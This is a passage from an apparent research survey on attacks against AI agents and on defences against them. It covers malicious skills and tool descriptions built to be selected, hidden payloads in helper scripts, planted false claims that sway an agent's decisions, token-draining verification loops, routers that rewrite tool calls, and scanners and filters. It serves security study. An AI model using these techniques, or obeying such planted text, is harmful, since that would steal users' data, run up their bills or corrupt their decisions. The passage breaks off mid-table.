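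Liu and colleagues ran the agent on each task twice, once with the standard skills and once with the attacker's skill added, and kept everything else the same. They sorted the 53 skills into nine fields and wrote one coordinator for each field. GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, all of which need at least two skills. The researchers used 45 tasks for practice and 491 for the test. Four people who didn't know which runs were under attack judged whether the agent had completed each task.

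The table gives results for single tasks. Its figures for tokens, time and calls cover only tasks in which the agent loaded the attacker's skill and completed both runs.

| Model | Loaded the skill | Tokens | Time | Extra skill calls | Tasks completed, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | +74% | +45% | 1.7 | 93.5% → 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | +67% | +92% | 2.2 | 93.6% → 94.3% |
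| Qwen3.7-Max | 81% | +68% | +10% | 1.4 | 93.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | +79% | +3% | 2.0 | 94.3% → 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | +50% | −11% | 1.7 | 93.0% → 94.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 97% | +81% | +27% | 1.4 | 93.8% → 93.4% |

Completion rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, well within ordinary variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), for example, ten identical evaluations of one agent gave success rates between 19.8% and 25.2%. A user who looks only at the results would therefore see no sign of this attack. Token use also rose only modestly, to less than double the usual amount, whereas a hostile server that withheld its result multiplied output tokens by 66 to 658.

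### Getting the agent to select it

The selection rates of 78% to 97% depend on how closely the test tasks resembled the practice tasks. The same model wrote both sets, and the researchers always installed the coordinator that matched the task's field.

Three experienced OpenClaw users who had no part in designing the attack wrote 30 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro loaded the skill in 10 of them (33%), compared with 80% on the benchmark. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, which is still far below 80%. Some of the tasks combined skills from different fields, which makes a coordinator for one field less relevant. In the 10 tasks where the agent loaded the skill, it used 45% more tokens and still completed the work.

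Liu and colleagues also gave four of the models only the task and the list of descriptions and asked which skills they would use. The models named the coordinator in only 5% to 14% of tasks. This result is harder to explain, because the researchers had expected the simpler test to overestimate selection, given that a full agent sometimes answers without loading any skill. However, they had tuned the final descriptions in the full agent, which may have favoured wording that works there.

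Tool developers similarly compete to have agents select their tools. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that choose a tool in two steps. A search program finds the five tool descriptions closest to the request, and the model picks one. The paper's attack, ToolHijacker, writes a tool description in two parts. The first summarises likely requests so that the search finds the tool, and the second is written to make the model pick it.

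Shi and colleagues tuned each description on five invented requests, with Llama-3.3-70B standing in for the target model, and tested it on 100 other wordings of the same task. GPT-4o picked the malicious tool 96% of the time on one collection of tools. In a separate test on a single task, the first part of the description alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but GPT-4o then picked it only 5% of the time, compared with 99% when the description had both parts.

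*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) retested ToolHijacker on GPT-5 and reported success rates of 81% and 89% on two collections. These rates measure how often the agent selected the attacker's tool, not how often harm followed. Once the tool is selected, its developer controls its replies and has the same powers as a hostile server.

### How much of the extra cost comes from the skill

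Token use can differ a good deal between two runs of the same task without any attack, which weakens the comparison of clean and attacked runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference reached 30-fold.

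Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but a hosted model's output can still vary between runs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that a single different tool call can change the rest of a run, and therefore its token count.

In an ablation, they tested three versions of the skill on 89 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro: the full attack, the full attack's body with a dull description, and the full attack's description with an almost empty body.

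| Version | Tasks in which the agent loaded it | Tokens, all 89 tasks | Extra calls, all 89 tasks | Tokens, when loaded | Extra calls, when loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 70 | +57.9% | 2.01 | +57.9% | 2.01 |
| Dull description | 3 | +29.1% | 1.08 | +44.4% | 1.67 |
| Empty body | 70 | +29.1% | 0.22 | +26.4% | 1.16 |

With the dull description, the agent loaded the skill in only three tasks, yet average token use still rose by 29.1%. Those three tasks cannot account for the rise. Taking them out leaves

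(89 × 29.1 − 3 × 44.4) / 86 = 28.6%

as the average increase in the 86 tasks where the agent never read the body. The description was still in the list, but one more short entry among 53 adds few tokens.

Random variation can produce a rise like this because of how percentages average. Suppose the attack does nothing, and every run uses either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens with equal probability. A quarter of the pairs go from 10,000 to 30,000, a rise of 200%, and a quarter go the other way, a fall of 67%. The rest don't change, so the average is a rise of 33%. In general, if X is the cost of the attacked run and Y that of the clean run, and both vary independently in the same way,

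mean(X/Y) = mean(X) × mean(1/Y) ≥ 1

with equality only if the cost never varies. A two-fold difference, with runs of 10,000 or 20,000 tokens, would give an average rise of 12.5%.

Variation between runs therefore probably explains part of the 28.6%, but it doesn't easily explain the extra calls. Unlike the 28.6%, the difference in the number of calls isn't biased by this variation, because rises and falls cancel out on average. But in the 86 tasks where the agent did not load the skill, it still made about 1.06 more calls per task than in the clean runs. The added description may have changed how the agent planned its work, or the clean runs may have been unusually short.

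The published figures may also contain an error. The full attack has the same values for all 89 tasks as for the 70 in which the agent loaded the skill. If both sets of figures are right, token use rose just as much in the other 19 tasks, where the agent never read the body. For the version with an empty body, the two sets imply that the agent made 3.2 fewer calls per task when it did not load the skill, which is hard to believe because most tasks need only two skills.

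If the published averages are roughly right, about half of the full attack's 58% increase also occurs without the harmful instructions. The other half seems to come from the skill's body, because when the body was almost empty, the agent loaded the skill equally often but token use rose no more than with the dull description. The ablation covers only one of the six models. Running the clean agent twice on every task would show how large the background increase is for the other five.

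The same problem affects the attack's formal success rate of 71% to 81%. An attack counts as successful if the agent loads the attacker's skill, uses every skill from the clean run and at least one more benign skill, and completes the task in both runs. An agent might use an additional skill on a second run by chance.

### Skills that do direct harm

A published skill can also contain instructions or code that harm the user. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 687 attacks in which the payload, the harmful part of the skill, was fixed. The attacks' goals included sending private data to the attacker, weakening access controls and falsifying a report. After each run, a program checked whether the harm had occurred, so the results do not depend on a comparison with a clean run.

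The success rate ranged from 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to 86% for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Both applications are coding agents, and an agent's vulnerability depends on the application as well as the model. Many payloads were in helper scripts, which agents usually run without reading. Such an attack only has to get the model to run a script that came with the skill.

Some attacks failed only because the agent never used the poisoned file. When the agent did use it, the attack succeeded in 41% of runs for Opus 4.7 and 91% for GPT-5.4. If an attack can succeed only when the agent uses the file, Opus 4.7 used it in about 66% of runs (the overall success rate of 27.4% divided by 41.3%). It explicitly refused in 38% of runs. So nearly half of the failed attacks on Opus 4.7 failed for reasons unrelated to recognising an attack, and an agent that read its skills more thoroughly might be easier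 to harm.

Ning and colleagues placed payloads only in files that agents had opened in at least 30% of ordinary runs of the same task. A real publisher could find such files by testing the skill on typical tasks before release, but would get lower rates with a badly chosen file.

Averaged over six agents, the attack succeeded and the user still got what they had asked for in 30% of runs. Opus 4.7 was more cautious, which reduced the share of tasks it completed from 61% with the clean skills to 48% with the poisoned ones.

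A fixed skill can also cause harm in a later task. In another 192 attacks, a script rewrote other files in the skill during one task, and the damage occurred when the agent used the skill again. These attacks succeeded 9% to 69% of the time. The attacker had written both steps before publication and so needed no contact with the victim.

### Planted statements that change a decision

Agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions, but they should be more careful with a document from someone who has a stake in the outcome. *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026), the task-tampering benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether such a person can change a decision within the user's own task by planting text in a document the agent has to read.

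The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: office work, software project maintenance and online marketplace disputes. The attackers have ordinary roles in these settings, such as vendor, outside programmer or seller. The user's request always determines which source the agent should rely on for the decision.

In one case, the agent must decide whether to refund the buyer of a used camera $2,799.99. The listing promised 20 frames per second, but the buyer measured about 8. The marketplace's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence, whatever the parties say about them. The seller adds text to its own evidence file. A direct order to deny the refund failed with all five models, but three denied it after the seller added an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre that the camera was in perfect order.

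For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote up to three texts for each of six kinds of influence, making 1,343 texts in all. They also wrote one text per case that combined several kinds. The table uses a different dispute, in which the platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99 and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The success rates are averages over all cases and the five models.

| What the planted text targets | Example | Success |
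|---|---|---|
| The goal | An order to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% |
| The rule for deciding | A supposed policy of adding repair costs to refunds | 21.2% |
| The consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% |
| The options available | A claim that the system cannot process a smaller amount | 19.0% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the $899.99 leaves out repair costs | 12.4% |
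| The current facts | A claim that the authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% |
| Several of these at once | | 21.8% |

Across all attacks, the success rate averaged 17.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 21.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate (11.1%) and DeepSeek V3.1 the highest (23.2%). Agents completed the user's task in 84% of attacked runs, compared with 95% of runs without planted text.

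The ranking of the six kinds of text is uncertain, partly because not every kind suited every case. Only false rules were clearly more effective than orders. In the 37 cases that had texts of all six kinds, false claims about the facts were the most effective (21.8%) and orders the least (9.4%). Tests that use only planted orders may therefore miss the more dangerous texts.

A low success rate also doesn't mean that the agents recognised the attack. GLM-5 explicitly considered and rejected the planted text in 25% of sampled runs. In another 61%, it neither followed nor mentioned the text, so it is unclear whether it would resist a better version of the attack.

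The 17% could be too high for agents in ordinary use, because every test task leads the agent to the decision the attacker wants to influence, which a real attacker cannot guarantee. It could also be too low, because the test request makes clear which source has authority and real users often leave that out. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel with free cancellation may not add that the hotel's own website overrides a guest review's claims about the terms.

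### What the attacker has to guess

An attack can succeed much less often when the attacker doesn't know the user's request, as happened with the planted passages in Wang and colleagues' retrieval experiments. Attackers compensate by preparing for likely tasks. Liu and colleagues tuned their descriptions on practice tasks, and Shi and colleagues invented requests. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took common queries from public collections and optimised a malicious tool's name, description and parameters against them.

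The experiments mostly test the attack on tasks of the same kind, so their success rates are for an attacker who guessed well. Suppose a user installs a malicious travel-coordinator skill and 5% of the user's tasks concern travel. If the agent loads the skill in 80% of those tasks, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on the benchmark, the attack reaches 4% of all the user's tasks. At the loading rate from the 30 independently written tasks, it reaches less than 2%.

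A publisher cannot respond to the agent's reaction by trying a second argument when the first fails. In the task-tampering benchmark, a single planted text that did not simply give an order succeeded in about 17% of cases. With three such texts, each tried in a separate run, at least one succeeded in 33% of cases. Combining several arguments in one text raised the rate only to 22%, and in the camera case the combined text failed with all five models, including the three that had accepted the service report.

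A publisher can recover some of this by publishing several texts. When Dai and colleagues gave the agent three malicious tools for the same job, it chose one of them 95% of the time.

Everyone who installs a skill gets the same text, so its publisher can target specific victims only by writing conditions into that text, where a reviewer can also read them.

The camera seller is in a better position because the seller knows that whoever handles the dispute will read the evidence file and decide about one particular refund. The seller still does not know how the user will word the request. An attacker with a role in the victim's business can choose the victim and predict the task fairly well without seeing the query or controlling any reply.

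## Tests on running agents and measurements of services in use

Most of the experiments so far used simplified agents, simulated tools or tasks that researchers wrote for the purpose. An agent in everyday use has a longer prompt and more tools, and its owner pays for its use, all of which affect what an attack costs. Some researchers have therefore attacked agents set up as their owners would run them. Others have signed up for services that people already use and checked whether the services change the text that passes through them.

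### Clawdrain: a withheld result on a working assistant

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang adapted the method of Zhou and colleagues, whose server withheld a result until the agent had written a long list several times. They built it into a skill for the OpenClaw assistant. They ran the assistant on its standard software, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and real billing, and asked it to fetch the latest BBC headline. The skill's instructions presented the list as a check that the news provider required. A companion script replaced the hostile server and released the headline at the end.

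The researchers wrote the instructions by hand, without an automated search for the best wording. They tested three versions.

| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens | Session total | Published multiple | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest skill | 3,600 | 425 | 28,000 | 1 | Yes |
| 50 numbers, 2 stages | 25,000 | 14,000 | 125,000 | 6 | Yes |
| 1,000 numbers, 3 stages | 25,000 | 14,000 | 190,000 | 7 | Yes |
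| 2,000 numbers, 5 stages | 34,000 | 28,000 | 249,000 | 9 | No |

The published multiples are meant to compare session totals, but 125,000 divided by 28,000 is 4.5, not 6. Each row also appears to come from a single run. Bai and colleagues found that token use can easily double between two runs of the same task, so the order of the three versions may be partly due to chance, though the overall increase is probably too large for chance to explain.

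Gemini accepted the shortest version and learned the required length from the script's first reply. When asked for 1,000 numbers, it made mistakes at the 372nd and 570th and had to start again both times. On the third attempt, it wrote a one-line program to produce the list, saved the result and reused it in every later call.

With 2,000 numbers, the script kept rejecting Gemini's lists until the model treated the verification as faulty. It then tried the honest skill, searched the web, stopped hung processes and returned to the original service. The run lasted over 11 minutes, compared with less than two for the 1,000-number version. It was the most expensive run and never produced a headline. Under a success rate that counts only completed tasks, it would be a failed attack, even though it would achieve the aim of an attacker who wants to run up a bill.

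Whether the owner notices depends on how they use the assistant. In a Telegram or Discord chat, OpenClaw shows every call, including the long lists. Its terminal interface shows only the agent's own progress messages, whose wording the skill can influence. A scheduled job shows nothing. OpenClaw users have reported jobs that consumed 5.7 million tokens overnight because of a faulty configuration, not an attack.

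### Why the multiple is so far below 658

Zhou and colleagues' highest figure was 658 times the normal output, about 94 times as large as *Clawdrain*'s 7. The two studies measure different things, though. Zhou and colleagues counted only the tokens the model wrote, while the 7 is based on the whole session, including the prompt and everything the model reread. Counting output alone, the 1,000-number version multiplied token use by 14,000/425, or 33. The gap then breaks down as

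658/7 ≈ 4.7 × 4.9 × 4.1

The factor of 4.7 comes from counting only output, which gives 33 instead of 7. The factor of 4.9 comes from the honest runs, which averaged 87 output tokens in the laboratory and 425 on OpenClaw. Only the factor of 4.1 comes from how much the attacked agents wrote, about 57,000 tokens against 14,000. Most of the difference between the two headline figures is therefore unrelated to how well the attack worked.

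*Clawdrain* attributes the gap mainly to Gemini's one-line program, but writing out three lists of 1,000 numbers would have taken only 3,000 tokens, at the paper's count of about one token per number. Even if the model had reread the lists ten times, the total would have been 30,000, less than a fifth of the 162,000 tokens that the attack added to the session. The lists were much shorter than those in the laboratory, where Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 13,600 tokens per call.

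The program would matter more against an attacker who asked for longer lists, because it replaces thousands of tokens with a command that stays short however long the list is. The laboratory agents could not run such a program because they could call only the hostile tool. The researchers suggest that a script could reject prepared lists by requiring a new value at each stage, but they did not test this.

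Access to other tools can also make an attack more expensive, as the failed run shows. An agent with only the hostile tool might have given up, but Gemini could still try a web search and a command line. As with the laboratory figures, the multiple would be much smaller for an agent that used the skill once during a long task.

### What coding agents do with a tampered call

A router can change a model's tool call after the model has written it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues built a router to test whether agent software would accept such changes. They sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. Calls with a replaced command always arrived in a valid format, and calls with a replaced software package did so 99.6% of the time. None of the agents checked whether the call was the one the model had written. A user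 or a sandbox could still stop a validly formatted call from running.

The July 2026 study *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested that next step. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. Most were shell commands, and the rest created or edited files. Such commands can do a lot of damage because a coding agent's tools run with the developer's authority, as Xie and colleagues point out.

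The agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) worked on three real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Each malicious call appeared once in each problem, at a randomly chosen turn, which gives 1,200 runs per setting. The router inserted the call in one of four ways:

- It replaced the model's whole response with the malicious call.
- It left the response as it was and added the call at the end.
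- It added the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
- It generated a new response in which the call blended in with the rest.

The agents blocked none of the calls with any of the four methods. If the 1,200 runs in each setting were independent, the true blocking rate would be below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. But the runs came from only three software problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

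That result is unsurprising because the agents were running in modes that approve every call automatically. The more useful test covered six stricter modes, including Claude Code's planning mode and Cursor's automatic review, and these also blocked nothing. Claude Code's planning mode tells the model not to change any files, but the router adds its call after the model has finished, so the instruction doesn't affect that call. The automatic reviewers send their own requests through the same router, which can tamper with those as well.

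The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves calls one by one, so the study doesn't show how often a developer would catch a malicious command. They also counted a call as unblocked whenever the agent let it run, even if the command then failed.

The damage was not obvious from the agents' work. In a separate test of Claude Code with four models, the share of problems solved fell by 0.9 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by 7.3 points with Kimi and Qwen. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average.

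The method may partly explain these small changes. To keep runs comparable, the researchers recorded the model's responses in clean runs, then replayed them with one altered. By their description, the responses after the altered one were also recordings, so the model could not notice a strange command in its history, warn the user or change course. Some models might do so with live responses, though only after the command had run.

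### The test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues also tested routers that other people run. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a hostile command can do no lasting harm. The agent worked on randomly selected command-line tasks and executed every call the router returned. Software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes, and a separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had changed a call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

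The researchers also sent access keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers as bait. If anyone later used a key, the researchers could trace it back to the router it had passed through.

| What the test found | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a returned tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
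| Later use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with conditions are the ones described earlier, and they are among the eight in the row above.

Nine of 428 is 2.1%. If the routers were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate *p* would be

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *p̂* = 9/428, *n* = 428 and *z* = 1.96, which gives about 1.1% to 3.9%. For the paid routers alone, one in 28 gives an interval from 0.6% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paying makes a router safer.

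*The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, describes its sample as a convenience sample from the grey market, where problems are most likely. The sample did not include the gateways that large companies run for their own staff. The 2.1% figure therefore applies to cheap and free routers of this kind and does not measure the risk to a company that chooses an established provider.

Routers often pass requests on to other routers. A developer may buy access from a reseller, whose router sends the request to an aggregator, which sends it to a third service, which contacts the company running the model. The developer sees only the reseller. The test measured whole chains, so a seller whose router "injected code" may only have passed on code that another router added, though the user's machine runs the same command either way. If several sellers depend on one bad aggregator, the nine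 cases are not independent, and the interval above is too narrow.

*The Cost of Proxies* notes that any service in the chain, or an automated scanner that searches for exposed keys, could have leaked the planted keys. The 17 cases show that somebody used a key after it had passed through the router, but they don't show that the router's operator stole it.

### Honest routers that end up exposed

A router's operator can be honest and still expose its users. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in two ways.

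The researchers first posted one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people then used the key to process 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens, including in more than seven Codex sessions. Some routers may keep their prices low by using leaked keys. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a service further along a chain had used theirs.

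The second demonstration used poorly protected decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people eventually built the decoys into their own working chains. About 2 billion tokens then passed through the decoys, in traffic that included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and 99 passwords, keys or other credentials.

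The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was approving its own calls, so no person would have seen a command before it ran. The owners of these sessions presumably did not know that their traffic went through a stranger's server. The researchers did not tamper with the traffic and kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

The decoys measured how many sessions an attacker could have reached, not how many attackers have reached. The 91% figure also covers only people whose requests ended up in unofficial chains. Developers who connect directly to a model provider may be more or less careful about automatic approval.

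### A later test that found no injected code

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart. They asked for code and installation instructions and checked the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because at a rate of 2.1%, a random sample of 20 routers would contain no malicious one about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰). The two samples also come from different markets. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accept credit cards or PayPal, whereas most of the 428 came from Chinese-language communities. Their requests also gave an attacker less to gain, since each stood alone, contained no real credentials and led to no executed tool calls. A router that attacks only auto-approved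 coding sessions would not have attacked them. Pooling the two results into a single rate would therefore be a mistake.

Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. In the first round, four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one router, although the requests had switched tools off. The calls named a tool that does nothing, and none appeared in the second round. They may have come from a model that ignored the setting, but an agent that executes every tool call it receives would still have run them.

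Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. In one case, the official count was 36 and three routers reported about 4,400. Either adding a long set of instructions to every request or inflating the token count would explain the difference. If the routers are adding text, they are changing what the model reads without showing the user, though perhaps for ordinary reasons such as imitating a particular coding program. At one of the five, the researchers could check the account balance, and the customer had paid for the extra tokens.

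Some routers may also have used a different model from the one they advertised. Seven of the ten cheapest routers and two of the other ten answered factual and reasoning questions less accurately than the official version of at least one of the two models tested. Substitution could explain this, but so could hidden instructions or different settings. A router operator would have a simpler motive for substitution than for hijacking an agent, because a cheaper model saves money on every request.

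### Browser extensions that can rewrite prompts

A browser extension can change the user's request before it leaves the computer and the answer before it appears on the screen. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, demonstrated both on ChatGPT with an extension that either altered the user's prompt to ask for insecure code or replaced the code that came back. In a second version, they assumed that the attacker had the user's password, and the attacker used it to change the account's custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every prompt. In June 2025, ChatGPT sent no notification of such a change, even when someone made it from another continent.

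The researchers tested the attacks on people with experience in programming and security. Ten of 13 missed the vulnerabilities from the extension, and seven of eight missed those from the custom instructions. With so few participants, the true miss rate for the extension could be from about 50% to 92%. The test also measures how well people spot insecure code, which they can miss just as easily when a model writes it by accident. The participants used a chat page and copied the code themselves, whereas an agent would have run it.

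In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions released on the Chrome Web Store between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 (2.8%) that were malicious and previously unreported. Some imitated well-known products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

These extensions mostly stole data or sent users to websites the attacker controlled. Seetharam and colleagues also list prompt hijacking among the techniques. An extension that diverts a prompt can read it and could rewrite it, but diverting a search to another website is not the same as changing an agent's instructions.

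Attackers can also take over an extension that people already trust. Ryu and colleagues cite a 2024–25 breach at the security company Cyberhaven that affected extensions with 2.6 million users, and another campaign that reached at least 3.2 million. Chrome now forbids extensions from downloading and running new code, so a reviewer can read the whole program. But the ban doesn't cover data, so while the user is typing, an extension can still fetch a sentence from a server to insert into the prompt.

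### Packages and servers that stole data

The best-documented incident involving a router is the compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies use to run their own routers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. Help Net Security reports that the malicious code could access every request and response on affected systems. It attributes the break-in to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch the wrong package. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* instead traces it to a publishing key that attackers stole through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner.

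The malicious LiteLLM versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker in that position could also have rewritten tool calls, but the published accounts describe theft. According to *the supply chain is the attack surface*, the same group attacked five software platforms within a week, including npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, where it attacked at least 28 packages.

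A hostile MCP server has also been found in use. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email, had started copying every message to an outside address. The tool otherwise worked normally, so the agent had no evidence of the copying.

Security flaws differ from attacks, though reports sometimes count them together. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the technology company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Such a vulnerability may be an honest mistake by the skill's author. LiteLLM likewise had a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its own provider keys to a server the user chose. Its developers fixed the flaw in August 2026.

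The label "incident" can also mislead. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft*, which classifies the router study as an incident because a thief emptied the planted wallet. The theft was real, but the thief took less than $50, and the money belonged to the researchers.

| Case | Who had control | Whose data or machine | What happened |
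|---|---|---|---|
| Nine injecting routers | Unknown attackers | The researchers' sandbox | Rewritten tool calls |
| Planted keys and wallet | Unknown attackers | The researchers | Theft |
| Leaked key and decoy routers | The researchers | Strangers | Exposure, with no tampering |
| ChatGPT extension | The researchers | Study participants | Rewritten prompts and code |
| Malicious AI extensions | Criminals | The public | Theft and redirection |
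| LiteLLM and postmark-mcp | Criminals or a rogue developer | The public | Theft |

The nine routers are the only cases in the table with both a real attacker and rewritten text. Other customers could use these routers, so there were probably victims, but the researchers saw only their own sessions. The other real attackers in the table mostly stole data. That may be because stolen keys are easy to sell, or because theft is easier to prove. Using a stolen key leaves a record, while a rewritten call looks like one the model wrote.

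### Attacks that these tests would miss

A field study can count only the attacks it triggers and recognises. If it detects a share *s* of malicious routers, the true rate is the observed rate divided by *s*. With an observed rate of 2.1%, the true rate would be 4.2% if the test caught half of the malicious routers and 10.5% if it caught a fifth. Nobody knows *s* for the 428 routers. The two routers with hidden conditions were counted only because the test happened to meet those conditions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other routers may have had conditions it did not meet.

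Planted keys similarly reveal a thief who uses them, but not one who stores them for later, sells them to a cautious buyer or recognises them as bait. Customers cannot detect a router that only copies conversations.

The number of routers is also a poor guide to the number of victims. *The Cost of Proxies* mentions Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases, while some free routers may have had hardly any users. Nine malicious routers could therefore have compromised a few dozen agents or many thousands. Neither router study counted how many other people used the services it tested.

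Both studies looked for malicious code, forbidden calls, stolen keys or false bills, but neither checked whether an agent's tools returned accurate information. A travel company's server that quotes €149 for a €90 room because the agent's call gave a limit of €150 would pass all of these tests. To catch it, a tester would need to know the real price or repeat the search with different limits.

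## Tests of defences

A defence can check the text an agent reads, the actions that follow, or where the text came from. Its test results depend a great deal on whether the attacker could react to it. In a static test, researchers replay attack texts written without the defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a text against the defence and revises the text based on the outcome. The operator of a hostile server can do some of this in ordinary use by watching which calls still arrive. A malicious publisher has to test against a copy of the defence before release instead.

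### Surprising text and uncertain answers

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds surprising. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n* )

so ordinary prose scores low and random characters score high. Zhou and colleagues tried such a filter against their server, which withholds a result until the agent has written several long lists. They scored the user's query and the first tool reply, and kept the higher value. The threshold was the highest score among the honest tools' descriptions, which was 39, 59 or 94 depending on the scoring model. The attack scored only 11 to 15, because its progress notices are fluent English. Overthink, which put a decoy puzzle in the user's query, also passed, at 15 to 19. A threshold low enough to catch either attack would probably block a good deal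 of honest text.

Fastowski and colleagues built a detector for altered queries that examines the model's answer rather than the query. For each answer, it takes three measures of the model's uncertainty, all based on the probabilities of the words the model chose or could have chosen. A classifier learns from these measures to separate answers to altered queries from answers to unaltered ones. The researchers rated the detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered case above a random unaltered one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

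Classifiers each trained on one known version of χmera averaged 95%, 87% and 89%. A single classifier for all three versions averaged only 59%, ranging from 52% to 64% across models. The versions affect uncertainty differently. On TriviaQA, an instruction to answer wrongly raised GPT-4o-mini's average entropy, one of the three uncertainty measures, from 0.18 to 0.94. But a false statement about the subject lowered Phi-3.5-mini's average entropy from 0.21 to 0.19, presumably because a model that has just been given an answer can repeat it with little uncertainty.

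Even the 95% may be too high, because the honest cases included only questions that the model had answered correctly. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise wrong answers. False alarms are another problem. A classifier with an AUC of 95% could catch 88% of altered queries while wrongly flagging 12% of honest ones. At those rates, if an attacker altered one query in 1,000, fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct.

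The detector is designed for an attacker who can change the query but not the response. A router can change both, and the response includes the probabilities that the detector needs. Fastowski and colleagues also expect that an attacker could choose wording that does not raise the model's uncertainty, but they leave this to future work. The answers in their tests were one to three words long, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on an agent that writes a dozen tool calls.

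### Scanning and rewriting skills

A scanner can read all of a skill before anyone installs it. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) tested scanners on 187 malicious skills, which language models had made from 17 official Anthropic skills. The harm came from the combination of instructions and scripts. In one example, the instructions and the script each have an innocent explanation on their own. The instructions recommend keeping connection details with each test case so that developers can reproduce it, and a helper script then copies the user's access token into the prompt.

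An open-source scanner caught 2% to 8% of such skills, the commercial Snyk Agent Scan caught 9% to 17%, and the skill marketplace ClawHub's scanner caught at most 1%. These rates are low partly because the program that made the skills rewrote any that a scanner flagged, but a real publisher can do the same with any publicly available scanner.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to scan skills on the user's own machine. For each skill, the model identifies the stated purpose, lists behaviour that goes beyond it, relates this behaviour to security principles and names the type of attack. On the 76 hardest skills, training raised the model's detection rate from 17.1% to 88.2%. GPT-5.4 detected one fewer (86.8%). These rates cover only malicious skills, so a scanner that flagged every skill would score 100%.

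A defender can clean a skill instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, the guardian, either to rewrite every skill before the session or to filter a skill's text each time the agent requested it. They tested both methods on 139 combinations of a task and a malicious skill from the Skill-Inject benchmark. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed.

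| Agent | No guardian | Rewritten beforehand | Filtered on request |
|---|---|---|---|
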